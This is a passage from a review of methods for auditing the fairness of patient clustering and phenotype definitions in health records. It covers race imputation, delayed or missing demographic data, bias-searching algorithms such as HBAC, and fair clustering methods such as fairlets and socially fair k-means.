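where the sums run over the group's unlabelled patients. Suppose a group has 2,000 unlabelled patients. The model classifies 400 of them as having the disease, with an average probability of 0.7, and the other 1,600 have an average probability of 0.1. The group then has an estimated 280 + 160 = 440 people with the disease, of whom the model finds 280, or 64%.

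Gao and Gronsbell tested the method on a model that detects depression from discharge summaries in MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive care records. Doctors had labelled 872 patients, and another 28,766 had no label. The method's estimates showed no significant difference in sensitivity or false positive rate between White and non-White patients. They had at least 43.5% less variance than estimates from the labelled patients alone, which made the margins of error about a quarter narrower. Matching that precision without the method would take about 1,540 labelled patients.

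Using data from unlabelled patients can also give misleading results. In simulations with 400 labelled patients, an older method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time when an assumption it relied on was false. With 1,000 labelled patients, the figure fell below 40% because the intervals became narrower around the wrong value. Infairness avoids this problem by including the score and the classification in its regression, which makes the errors average out in large samples.

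An auditor could use the same method on a cluster by treating membership as the classification. The labelled patients would have to be a random sample and could not include any used to form the cluster. A sample taken only from the cluster would show its precision but not which patients it misses. This gap is common in research on disease definitions. In one review, all 33 studies that validated definitions of heart attack reported precision, but only 11 reported sensitivity.

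Labels can also be wrong. *Unsupervised Global CBC/RUO/CPD Phenotyping Identifies Haematological Clusters Enriched for Thrombocytopenia Severity*, which clustered routine blood counts, based its labels on doctors' notes and warns that some were uncertain. If doctors missed depression more often in one group and wrote nothing about it, chart reviewers would miss it too, and the audit could find equal sensitivity across groups when it actually differs.

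### Fairness tests of phenotype definitions

Phenotype definitions written by experts raise the same problem as clusters, because researchers rarely know who truly has the disease. *Assessing Phenotype Definitions for Algorithmic Fairness* (Sun, Bhave and colleagues, 2022) tested five published definitions of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, on records from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital. The table gives the number of patients who met each definition and, among those recorded as Black or White, the share who were Black.

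| Main requirement, besides a code for Crohn's disease | Patients | Black share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,933 | 12% |
| No earlier history of Crohn's disease | 7,307 | 13% |
| No earlier history, and five diagnoses in four years | 2,154 | 13% |
| Hospital stay or emergency visit, adults only | 3,257 | 20% |
| Hospital stay or emergency visit | 1,075 | 17% |

The definitions that require a hospital stay or an emergency visit include a larger share of Black patients. Sun and colleagues suggest that Black patients at this hospital are more likely to receive care for the disease in an emergency, while White patients are more likely to receive it at outpatient visits. A researcher who chose a definition without checking this would unknowingly affect the racial makeup of the study group.

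To estimate sensitivity and precision without labels, the researchers counted a patient as having Crohn's disease if at least three of the five definitions included them. They call this majority vote a "silver standard". Comparing a definition with it measures agreement with the other definitions. All five depend on diagnosis codes, so anyone whom doctors never diagnosed counts as not having the disease, and the vote can't reveal a group whose illness often goes undiagnosed.

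The results for type 2 diabetes varied just as much. The strictest of three definitions included 6,155 patients, 47% of them women. The other two each included more than 126,000, of whom 54% and 56% were women. One definition was more sensitive for women and Black patients, another for men and White patients. The third, which counted insulin as a qualifying drug, was about equally sensitive for all these groups. Sun and colleagues suggest that leaving out insulin explains the gaps, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the gaps run in opposite directions in the two definitions that leave it out.

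Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identify and mitigate bias in electronic phenotyping*, compared nine ways of identifying pneumonia and sepsis in MIMIC-III, using 1,419 patients with pneumonia, 1,096 with sepsis and equal numbers of patients without the disease. For pneumonia, the racial gap in selection rates was 0.006 for a rule written by experts and 0.142 for most of the other methods, which supports their conclusion that the rule was much less biased than machine learning. For sepsis, the rule's gap was 0.140, close to the 0.149 of logistic regression, a standard statistical model. The rule's racial gap in sensitivity for sepsis was 0.093, compared with 0.004 for logistic regression without race as an input.

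These numbers are weak evidence about ordinary diagnosis, because the patients without the disease were all newborns. A model can easily tell an adult with pneumonia from a newborn, which would explain why several methods had no gap in sensitivity. If a model makes almost no mistakes, the gap in its selection rates roughly equals the difference between the groups' disease rates in the sample. The 0.142 gap may therefore reflect the racial mix of the adults and newborns the researchers chose.

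### Small samples and many comparisons

*KAISEN* (2026), a paper on how audits of clinical models fail, gives three possible explanations for an audit that finds no disparity: none exists, the auditor tested the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one. The audit's output looks the same in all three cases, so a clean result isn't proof of fairness.

A margin of error helps identify groups that are too small for a reliable comparison. In the high-need cluster, the gap at equal need is 40 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 12 points either way. If the hospital had a tenth as many patients, the margin would be about 38 points, and the same gap would be barely distinguishable from zero. Detecting smaller gaps requires larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70%, an auditor needs about 290 high-need patients in each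 group, but group B has only 80.

Infairness can't fully solve this problem. When Gao and Gronsbell simulated 100 labelled patients, with about 40 in the smaller group, its confidence intervals, like those of the other methods, contained the true value less often than they should have. With so few labels, an auditor should review more charts from the smaller group, which Infairness allows if the charts are chosen at random within each group. The auditor can also set the largest acceptable gap in advance and test whether the real gap is smaller. Passing that test is a better reason to call a cluster fair than finding no significant difference.

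Large numbers of clusters cause the opposite problem, false alarms. Auditing 70 clusters by race and by sex requires at least 140 comparisons. With the usual 5% threshold, about seven would be significant even if no cluster had a real gap. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which raises the gap needed for significance from 2 standard errors to about 3.6. In the example, the difference in selection rates (30% compared with 18%) is 3.4 standard errors, so it would be significant under the usual threshold but not the corrected one. The gap at equal need is 6.5 standard errors and would be significant under both. An auditor who names the most important clusters and groups beforehand needs a weaker correction and is less likely to miss real gaps.

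Reporting only the difference between the best and worst group is also misleading when there are many small groups. Suppose a cluster truly includes 80% of high-need patients in each of ten groups, and the auditor has data on 50 such patients per group. The highest and lowest estimates will differ by about 17 percentage points on average by chance. Gao and Gronsbell cite a method that avoids this by calculating margins of error for all the groups jointly.

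### When fairness measures conflict

Some measures can't all be equal at once. If π is the share of a group with high need, s the share of high-need patients in the cluster, and f the share of other patients in the cluster, the group's selection rate is

$$P(\text{in the cluster}) = s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)$$

If s and f are the same in both groups but π differs, the selection rates must also differ, unless s equals f, which would mean the cluster is unrelated to need. Suppose the hospital adjusted its cluster so that group B had the same s and f as group A, 80% and 13%. The cluster would then contain 40% of group B and 30% of group A.

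Equal selection rates would therefore be the wrong target for this hospital. Suppose the cluster contained 30% of group B, or 60 people. With f at 13%, 16 of them would have fewer than three conditions and 44 would have high need. The ratio of the selection rates would be 1.0, but the cluster would include 55% of high-need patients in group B and 80% of those in group A. Clustering methods that force every cluster to have the same mix of groups can cause this problem.

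Ding and colleagues' pneumonia experiment shows a more extreme conflict. They set a separate cutoff for each racial group in a logistic regression that didn't use race, to make the selection rates more equal. The gap in selection rates fell from 0.142 to 0.025, but the gap in sensitivity rose from 0.000 to 0.247. The model had been finding pneumonia equally well in both groups, but with the new cutoffs it missed a much larger share of the cases in one group than in the other. Because the controls were newborns, the size of this effect isn't a reliable guide to real hospitals, but the conflict would arise wherever a disease is more common in one group and a model detects it well.

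An auditor who calculates every measure and then picks one can make almost any cluster look fair. Sun and colleagues recommend choosing the priority before building a phenotype definition, and the same advice applies to clusters. For an offer of nurse calls, the share of high-need patients who are included matters most, because an unnecessary call does little harm. For a risky treatment, the hospital should give more weight to precision. If need itself is uncertain because one group has worse records, a difference in selection rates can still serve as a warning sign, because measuring it doesn't depend on diagnoses that doctors may have missed.

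## How to audit when group membership is missing or unknown

An auditor can't compare how a cluster affects different groups without knowing who belongs to each group. Health records often lack a patient's race, because nobody entered it or because someone removed it to protect privacy. The auditor can estimate race from names and addresses. It is harder to detect harm to a group that nobody thought to compare, such as patients who need an interpreter. Algorithms can search for such groups, but some they find will have done worse only by chance.

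### How often race is missing or wrong

Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the EHRs of 5.86 million US primary care patients to their census answers. The EHR had no race or ethnicity for 19.3% of them. The share ranged from 17.7% of White patients to 35.2% of Asian patients and 39.1% of Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, a difference that a researcher with only the EHR can't see.

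Among patients with a race entry in both the EHR and the census, 8.0% had entries that disagreed. Some of the disagreement probably comes from intake forms. Most patients recorded as multiracial in the census but as a single race in the EHR came from large practices with no multiracial patients on file, which suggests that the forms didn't offer the option. The census isn't a perfect standard either, since 5.1% of people had different entries in two recent census surveys.

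These gaps can hide a disparity. When race was taken from the EHR, 13.7% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients had a type 2 diabetes diagnosis, compared with 12.4% of White patients. When race was taken from the census, the figures were 17.0% and 11.5%, a difference of 5.5 percentage points instead of 1.3.

Insurers often know even less about group membership. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care* (Gourevitch, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used data from Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, which had self-reported race for only 19% of its members. A statistical model imputed race for the other 81%.

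### Estimating race from names and addresses

The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which came out of research on health disparities. It combines a_r, the share of people with the patient's surname who belong to race r, and b_r, the share of that race's members who live in the patient's area. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the patient belongs to race r, where the sum runs over every race k:

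$$P(r \mid \text{surname, area}) = \frac{a_r\, b_r}{\sum_{k} a_k\, b_k}$$

Suppose, to keep the example to two groups, that 60% of people with a patient's surname are White and 40% are Black. The patient's neighbourhood is home to 0.1% of the state's White residents and 0.4% of its Black residents. The probability that the patient is Black is then

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.4}{0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.16}{0.22} \approx 73\%$$

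A later version, BIFSG, adds the first name. If the patient's first name is twice as common among White people as among Black people, the White term doubles from 0.06 to 0.12, and the probability that the patient is Black falls to 0.16/0.28, or 57%.

Multiplying the terms assumes that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race. This is often false. For example, relatives with the same surname tend to live near each other (Xin, Hooker and Huang, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, 2026). The method also needs tables of names by race, which few countries have, so researchers use it mostly in the United States (*ℓBISG*, 2026).

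Marriage is another source of error. The formula will probably classify a Hispanic woman as White if she takes her husband's surname, Miller. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, checked BIFSG against the self-reported race of voters in six southern states. It correctly classified 55.2% of Asian women, compared with 64.8% of Asian men, and 79.0% of Hispanic women, compared with 85.8% of Hispanic men. In North Carolina, old voter files provided earlier surnames. Among Hispanic women there who had changed their surname and shared it with a partner of another race, the method was right for 10.9% using the current surname and 50.6% using the earlier one. Hospitals that keep former surnames could make the same correction, and cancer registries already use maiden names where they have them.

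### How imputation errors change a gap

In the earlier audit example, a hospital's "high-need" cluster included 160 of the 200 high-need patients in group A and 32 of the 80 in group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. Suppose the hospital has to impute group membership, and the method misclassifies 20 patients from each group as members of the other. The imputed groups still have 200 and 80 members, but a quarter of the patients in imputed group B belong to group A.

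| | In the cluster, group A | In the cluster, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 160 of 200 (80%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 40 points |
| Imputed groups, errors unrelated to care | 152 of 200 (76%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 26 points |
| Imputed groups, errors follow the neighbourhood | 168 of 200 (84%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 54 points |

In the second row, the misplaced patients are typical of their true groups, so each imputed group is a blend of the two and the gap shrinks. If q_A and q_B are the shares of each imputed group that really belong to it, then

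$$\text{gap}_{\text{imputed}} = (q_A + q_B - 1) \times \text{gap}_{\text{true}}$$

Here that is (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) × 40 = 26.

The third row is more realistic, because the method makes more mistakes in some places than in others. *STRATA* (2025) cites research that found it often misclassifies members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. Suppose the cluster includes 14 of the 20 misplaced patients from group B, who live in wealthier areas with good access to care, and 6 of the 20 from group A, who live in poorer areas. The imputed groups now differ partly because their neighbourhoods differ, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

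An auditor who sees only the third row and knows how many patients the method misplaces can't recover the true gap, which could be anywhere from 19 to 89 points depending on which patients are misplaced. Xin and colleagues cite a proof that names and addresses alone usually give a range for the disparity rather than a single value. The range is still useful here because group B is worse off at both ends.

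Both kinds of distortion appeared when Xin and colleagues matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters with the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and sex. By self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. Blending alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the gap by imputed race was $3.42 because both the imputation and the premiums depend on where people live. Controlling for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment narrowed the gap to $1.74 by self-reported race and $2.27 by imputed race. The inflation may be smaller for medical outcomes because they vary among people of the same age and sex within a ZIP code, while the premiums in this dataset don't.

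The method's accuracy can look better than it is. In the same data, 74% of the voters whom BIFSG labelled Black were Black. But it labelled only 65% of all Black voters as Black, and 32% as White. *STRATA* gives an overall accuracy of 85% for BISG on Florida voters, but this figure depends heavily on the share of voters in groups that are easy to classify.

Colorado's draft testing framework and a New York circular letter to insurers both envision using inferred race when insurers have no direct data. An insurer tested with inferred race could fail because of where its customers live, or pass because blending groups together hid a real gap between them.

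### Probabilities instead of labels

Auditors can avoid some errors by keeping each person's estimated probabilities of belonging to each group. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* assigned each borrower to the most likely group, which treats a probability of 51% the same as one of 99%. Gourevitch and colleagues instead counted a person with a 73% probability of being Black as 0.73 of a Black patient. For their regressions, they drew each person's race at random from the probabilities, repeated this ten times and combined the results, so the margins of error reflect the uncertainty about race.

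The study found that Black patients paid about $252 more out of pocket for a pregnancy and birth than White patients, after adjustment for age, health and other factors. The insurer's model also used race data from the state's vaccine registry, so it was probably more accurate than one using only names and addresses, but it identified only 74.8% of Hispanic members, compared with 99.1% of White members. Nearly all the patients in the study were women, for whom surnames are least reliable. The accuracy figures come from members who chose to report their race, and the 81% who did not may be harder to classify. The insurer uses these data to reward health systems for reducing disparities, so errors can affect payments.

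Weighting doesn't help when the errors are related to the outcome. A newer method, BIRDiE, corrects for this by assuming that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded factors. Married names break that assumption if women who marry outside their group differ from those who don't. Dasanaike found that BIRDiE nearly doubled the estimated gap in party registration between Asian men and women. That figure shouldn't be applied to health outcomes, but women in mixed marriages could easily differ in income and insurance too.

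An auditor could also infer race from diagnoses and test results, as the RIDDLE network did. That would be circular in an audit of care, because patients' inferred race would depend on the care they received.

### When race arrives late

Some missing data are recorded later. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) used a registry of more than 1,000 US primary care practices that dates every update to a record, so they could reconstruct what an auditor would have seen at any point in the past. Of 5.3 million adults whose race was eventually recorded, over 73% had a delay, and for more than half of all patients the delay was at least 60 days.

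Patients with a delay were older, had more visits and were less healthy. They were also more often White (81.2%, compared with 77.5% of those without a delay) and less often Hispanic. The delays seem to depend largely on software, since they varied strongly with the practice's record system and were less common where practices also used software for billing and administration. The dates show when information reached the registry, so a practice may have known a patient's race earlier, but an outside auditor would still have had to wait.

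To measure the effect, the researchers took 1.78 million patients from the first quarter of 2018 and kept their health outcomes fixed. Right after the quarter ended, only 59% had a recorded race. An audit at that point would have left out the other 41%, who tended to be sicker, and underestimated most rates of illness and testing. For example, the estimated share of Hispanic patients who had a long-term blood sugar test would have been 5.6 percentage points too low.

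Nationally, the average error in a group's rate was 2.15 points. Errors in the gaps between groups were smaller, averaging between 0.6 and 2.1 points for the six outcomes, because most groups' rates were too low and the errors partly cancelled out. But in Arkansas, an early audit would have found almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, when the gap was over five points. At single practices, 13.4% of the estimates were off by more than 10 points, probably in part because one or two missing patients can change a group's rate a lot when a practice has few patients from that group.

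Imputing race with BIFSG reduced the average error in groups' rates for all six outcomes, though sometimes only slightly. It significantly reduced the average error in the gaps between groups for only three: diabetes diagnoses, blood sugar tests and electrocardiograms. The method tended to overestimate rates for minority groups but never for White patients, so more accurate rates didn't reliably make the gaps more accurate.

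Waiting for patients' race to be recorded works better, but it is slow. Three years later, 99.85% of the patients had a recorded race and the average error was below 0.1 points. Gosciak and colleagues' figures exclude the roughly 11% of patients whose race never appeared in the registry. A hospital can't leave a care programme unaudited for three years, so it should ask patients for their race sooner and repeat early audits as more data arrive. Gosciak and colleagues also warn that a provider could time an audit to take advantage of the delays.

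### Groups that nobody thought to compare

Even with complete data on race, an audit can miss bias against groups it does not check. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 66 (90%) compared demographic groups, nearly always by legally protected characteristics. Sex appeared in 67% of the studies, race or ethnicity in 64% and age in 36%. Only 19% used socioeconomic groups such as type of insurance, 14% used clinical groups and 5% used features of the equipment or hospital. None used disability, although it is legally protected. The review covered only papers that mention "bias mitigation", so it may have missed studies that examine clinical subgroups without using that term.

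The researchers then interviewed 28 patients, clinicians, developers and others about three predictive tools under consideration at Stanford Health Care. From the interviews, they identified 11 groups that might be at risk, most of them defined by clinical or socioeconomic factors. One tool alerts doctors when a repeat blood test is probably unnecessary. A clinician worried about patients on blood thinners, who may need several days of monitoring even when their results look stable. Another tool checks electrocardiograms for signs of a rare thickening of the heart muscle, and a developer noted that patterns suggesting disease in most people can be normal in young Black athletes. The third tool predicts hospital readmission, and interviewees mentioned patients with limited English, who may not understand their discharge instructions. None of the 73 studies had compared patients by English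 proficiency.

Most of these are concerns rather than measured failures, and they come from one health system. But a developer reported that earlier versions of the readmission tool had worked less well for some patients, including those with diabetes or mental illness. Mahamadou and colleagues also cite a test of a breast cancer screening system. The system was fair by race, ethnicity and age, so it would have passed an audit by demographic group alone, but it did worse for certain types of image and tumour.

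### Bias-aware clustering

Interviews depend on somebody thinking of the right group. Hierarchical bias-aware clustering (HBAC) searches for one in the data instead. The analyst first chooses a number for each person that measures the result of concern, such as 1 for anyone the algorithm flagged and 0 for everyone else. The search then goes as follows:

1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Choose the cluster in which the results vary most, skipping any chosen before.
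3. Split it in two with k-means, or with k-modes if the columns are categories. The split uses people's characteristics and ignores their results.
4. Keep the split if both halves have at least a minimum number of members.
5. Return to step 2 until no cluster is left to try or the search reaches a set number of rounds.

For yes-or-no results, the choice in step 2 makes the algorithm examine the most evenly mixed clusters first, even if another cluster has worse results. If a share p of a cluster is flagged, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), which is largest when p is 50%. A cluster with 50% flagged has a standard deviation of 0.50, and one with 95% flagged has 0.22.

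Among many clusters, some will have worse results purely by chance. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, therefore add a test on new data. They search for clusters in 80% of the records, assign each person in the remaining 20% to the nearest cluster centre, and compare the results inside each cluster with those outside it. For yes-or-no results they use a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts differ from those expected if rates were equal. They also make the significance threshold stricter in proportion to the number of clusters.

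In simulations with no true bias, the clusters differed clearly in the data used to find them, but the differences vanished in the held-out data. Without the stricter threshold, false alarms were still much more common than the intended 5%. However, the stricter threshold makes the test miss more real differences.

### The Dutch student grants

Holstege and colleagues applied the method to an algorithm used by DUO, the Dutch government's student finance agency. From 2012 to 2023, DUO gave students a risk score to help choose whom to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The score depended mainly on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. It affected more than 350,000 students and disadvantaged those with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

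DUO had no data on individual students' origins. European privacy law restricts the collection of ethnic data, and the exception in the EU AI Act for detecting bias is narrow. HBAC divided 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters without this information:

| Cluster | Students | Typical members | High risk score | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | University students, far from parents | 3% | 10% |
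| 2 | 123,203 | Mostly higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | More vocational students, close to parents | 50% | 41% |

In the held-out data, 49% of cluster 3 had a high risk score, compared with 14% of everyone else.

This is a weaker test of the method than it appears. The researchers clustered students by the same three characteristics that largely determine the score, so the clusters were almost certain to differ in score. DUO's rules already showed that vocational students living near their parents scored high. The audit needed outside data to connect those students with migration, and Statistics Netherlands supplied the share of students with a non-European background for combinations of education, age and distance. Because everyone with the same combination falls into the same cluster, the cluster estimates should be close to the true shares.

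That last step may be the most useful part for health care. A hospital could send a statistics office the characteristics that define its clusters and receive only group totals, without holding any patient's ethnicity. It could also run HBAC on its high-need patients, marking those the nurse programme leaves out with a 1, and include columns such as language and distance from the clinic. The example hospital is too small for this, since a fifth of its 280 high-need patients is only 56 people.

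### Other searches, including two in health care

Subset scanning looks directly for the group whose results differ most from what the auditor expected. The expected number can come from a model's predictions, or from the average for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If a group has C bad results and the auditor expected B, a common score for C above B is

$$F = C \ln\frac{C}{B} + B - C$$

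A group with 30 missed diagnoses where the auditor expected 15 scores 5.8. A group with 3 where the auditor expected 1 scores 1.3, even though it has three times the expected rate, because three cases could easily occur by chance.

An auditor can't check every possible group, because ten columns of five categories each, with any combination of categories allowed within a column, produce about 820 trillion groups. The scan therefore works on one column at a time. It ranks the column's five categories by the ratio of actual to expected cases. The best combination is always the top one, the top two, or so on up to all five, so the scan has to check only five options instead of 31. It repeats this for each column until the score stops rising, then starts again from other starting points. To check whether chance could explain the result, the auditor simulates many datasets in which the expected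 numbers are correct, runs the whole search on each, and counts how often it finds a score at least as high as the real one.

*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* describes AFISP, a method for finding patient groups on which a clinical model may perform worse and characterising them in terms clinicians can understand. AFISP found significant performance gaps between groups in a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate. The method requires data on patient outcomes, so it suits audits of predictions better than audits of discovered clusters.

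Embeddings are harder to search because their columns have no names. *Uncovering Latent Subgroups* (Rahman and Ogbuokiri, 2026) uses spectral clustering, which links each item to the most similar ones and divides the resulting network where the links are weakest. A network with k nearly separate parts has k eigenvalues close to zero, followed by a jump, so the analyst can use the position of the jump to choose the number of groups. On embeddings of chest X-rays, the method found stable groups with performance gaps that comparisons by demographic label had missed. The same procedure would run on embeddings of patient records, but someone would have to read the records in each group to find out what the patients have in common.

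### What a search can't settle

An audit that searches for groups is itself a form of pattern discovery and has the same weaknesses. If most columns in its data count visits and tests, the groups it finds will reflect access to care. It can also miss small groups. The researchers in the Dutch audit considered no clusters smaller than 5,000 students, about 3% of the data they searched, so a smaller harmed group could not have had its own cluster.

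A search also can't find a group that the columns don't describe. Mahamadou and colleagues note that hospitals don't reliably record limited English or unstable housing, and recommend adding standard fields for them, such as whether a patient used an interpreter. Held-out data protect against chance findings but don't solve this problem. If doctors rarely test a certain group, its illnesses will be missing from both the held-out data and the data used for the search.

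When a difference is real, someone has to decide whether it is unfair. Investigators had established whether the grant was justified for only 3,179 of the Dutch students, so the audit compared how often students got a high score rather than how often the score was wrong. Under EU law, a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group can be justified if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

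Hospitals face similar judgements. If the Stanford tool rarely advises doctors to skip blood tests for patients on dialysis, the reason may be that their results change too fast for skipping tests to be safe, and a kidney specialist could confirm this. If patients with limited English keep returning to hospital because their instructions are in English, they need translated instructions, which a more accurate prediction of who will return would not provide.

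## Clustering methods with fairness constraints

If an audit finds that clusters disadvantage a group, an analyst can build a fairness requirement into the clustering. In most of the research, the requirement is either that every cluster has a similar mix of groups or that the clusters fit each group equally well. These two requirements can produce very different clusters from the same patients. Both need data on who belongs to which group, and if race is imputed, clusters balanced by imputed race may not be balanced by actual race.

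### Balance and fairlets

Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, proposed a form of representation parity based on a measure called balance. For two groups, A and B, the balance of a cluster C is the ratio of the smaller group in it to the larger:

$$\text{balance}(C) = \min\left(\frac{|C \cap A|}{|C \cap B|},\ \frac{|C \cap B|}{|C \cap A|}\right)$$

A cluster with equal numbers from both groups has a balance of 1, and a cluster with only one group has a balance of 0. The balance of a whole clustering is that of its least balanced cluster.

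The method first divides the patients into "fairlets", small sets that each have the required balance. If the two groups are equal in size, a fairlet can be a pair with one patient from each group, and the method chooses the pairs so that partners are as similar as possible. An ordinary clustering algorithm then groups the fairlets. Merging sets that have the required balance always produces a set that also has it, so the final clusters need no correction.

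Chierichetti and colleagues tested two clustering objectives on three datasets, one of which contained 1,000 records of diabetes patients. They clustered these patients by numeric attributes such as age and time in hospital, and balanced the clusters by sex. In four of the six tests, the balance of the standard algorithms' clusters fell to 0 as the number of clusters grew. The fairlet method maintained balance but produced less compact clusters. A balance of 0 is only weak evidence of bias when clusters are small, since three patients chosen at random have a 25% chance of all being the same sex.

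### Socially fair k-means

Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2020), in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, ignore the mix of groups and look at how far patients are from their cluster's centre. Ordinary k-means can leave a small group far from every centre. Socially fair k-means instead minimises the average squared distance for the group that is worse off:

$$\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k}\ \max\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \lVert x_i - \mu_{(i)} \rVert^2,\ \ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \lVert x_i - \mu_{(i)} \rVert^2\right)$$

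Here μ₍ᵢ₎ is the centre nearest to patient i. The algorithm works like ordinary k-means, except that it places the centres to minimise the larger of the two averages. Within a cluster, the best centre always lies on the line between the mean positions of group A and group B, so the search is quick.

On US census data, ordinary k-means produced average squared distances to cluster centers that were up to 15% higher for women than for men. Socially fair k-means removed that difference and raised the overall average by at most 2.2%. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, it raised the overall average by up to 4.1%. None of the data came from health care.

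### Both methods on eight patients

Suppose a clinic has eight patients with severity scores from 0 to 10. The four patients in group A score 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the four in group B score 4, 10, 10 and 10. An analyst wants to group them into two clusters.

Ordinary k-means finds a mild cluster with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 4, and a severe cluster in which everyone scores 10. Each cluster contains three patients from one group and one from the other, so the balance is one third.

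To reach a balance of 1, the fairlet method pairs each patient in A with one in B. The closest pairing is (0, 4), (0, 10), (0, 10) and (10, 10). Replacing each pair with its average gives 2, 5, 5 and 10, and k-means puts the first three pairs together. Two patients with the highest possible score are now in the cluster that used to be mild.

Socially fair k-means keeps the original clusters but moves the centre of the mild cluster from 1 to 1.46, closer to the group B patient who scores 4.

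| | Ordinary k-means | Fairlets | Socially fair k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 4, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 4 |
| Second cluster | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Centres | 1 and 10 | 4 and 10 | 1.46 and 10 |
| Balance | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Average squared distance, group A | 0.75 | 12 | 1.61 |
| Average squared distance, group B | 2.25 | 18 | 1.61 |
| Total squared distance | 12 | 120 | 12.9 |

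Requiring perfect balance raises the total tenfold, from 12 to 120. Differences within the pairs account for 108 of the 120, so using more clusters could never bring the total below 108. Chierichetti and colleagues saw the same limit in their experiments.

The fairlet clusters also fit group B worse than group A. *Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair Clustering* (2021) notes that both standard and equal-share methods can leave some groups with higher costs. Socially fair k-means equalises the averages in this example by moving a centre, but nobody changes cluster. The move therefore makes no difference if a hospital decides whom to treat from the cluster label alone. It matters only if the hospital uses the centre, for example to design a care plan for the cluster's typical patient.

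Simoes, P and MacCarthaigh, in *Towards Fairer Centroids in k-means Clustering*, object that socially fair k-means averages over all clusters, so a group's bad fit in one cluster can be offset by a good fit in an unrelated one. They instead look at the worst-off group within each cluster. In the example, this would move the mild cluster's centre to 2, which is equally far from the patients in both groups.

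### How strict to be

An analyst can ask for less than perfect balance. Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann (2026), in *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale*, set the target with a tolerance λ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{target balance} = (1-\lambda) \times \text{balance of the whole dataset}$$

The eight patients have a balance of 1. With a tolerance of 0, the lowest total squared distance is 120, and with a tolerance of 0.5 it is 76.8. With a tolerance of two thirds or more, ordinary k-means meets the target and the total falls to 12. One of the researchers' test datasets contains 101,763 records of diabetes patients in US hospitals. Of these, 47,055 are male and 54,708 are female, which gives a balance of 0.86. A tolerance of 0.2 would allow a cluster to be 41% male and 59% female, or the reverse.

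Balance is a crude target when groups differ in size. If group B makes up 20% of patients, the dataset's balance is 0.25, but a cluster that is 80% group B has the same balance and would pass. With three groups, Mantuano and colleagues use the lowest ratio between any two. If the groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of patients, a cluster with 75%, 12.5% and 12.5% meets even the strictest target, although the middle group's share has fallen by more than half. Setting a separate minimum and maximum share for each group would prevent both problems. Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024) describe this approach in *Fair Clustering* as the most prominent form of group fairness.

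Researchers usually report the "price of fairness", the best total with the constraint divided by the best total without it. This ratio is 10 for the fairlets in the example and about 1.07 for socially fair k-means. Dickerson and colleagues point out that it measures how compact the clusters are, not what happens to the people in them, and that papers rarely calculate it for each group. Two balanced clusterings can have the same total even if one moves mainly members of group A out of their natural clusters and the other moves mainly members of group B.

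### Recent methods

Older methods have to optimise every patient's assignment at once, which is slow for millions of records and gives no rule for the next patient. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Model-Based Clustering*, address both problems with a mixture model, a relative of the latent class models described earlier. They fit the model while penalising the largest difference between the shares of each group that fall into a cluster:

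$$\text{Gap} = \max_{k} \left|\frac{|C_k \cap A|}{|A|} - \frac{|C_k \cap B|}{|B|}\right|$$

In the earlier hospital example, the "high-need" cluster contained 30% of group A and 18% of group B, a gap of 12 percentage points.

The fitted model gives a formula for the probability that a new patient belongs to each cluster. The formula doesn't use the patient's group, so a hospital could apply it without asking patients their race. The clusters will stay balanced only if new patients resemble those in the original data.

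Park and colleagues tested the method on bank, credit and census data, but not on health records. The method took an average of 253 seconds on 2.46 million US census records, balanced by sex, compared with 2,218 for a fast version of fairlets and 5,053 for another method. The gap was 0.2 percentage points. Fitting the model to only 5% of the records and then assigning the rest raised the clustering cost by about 1%.

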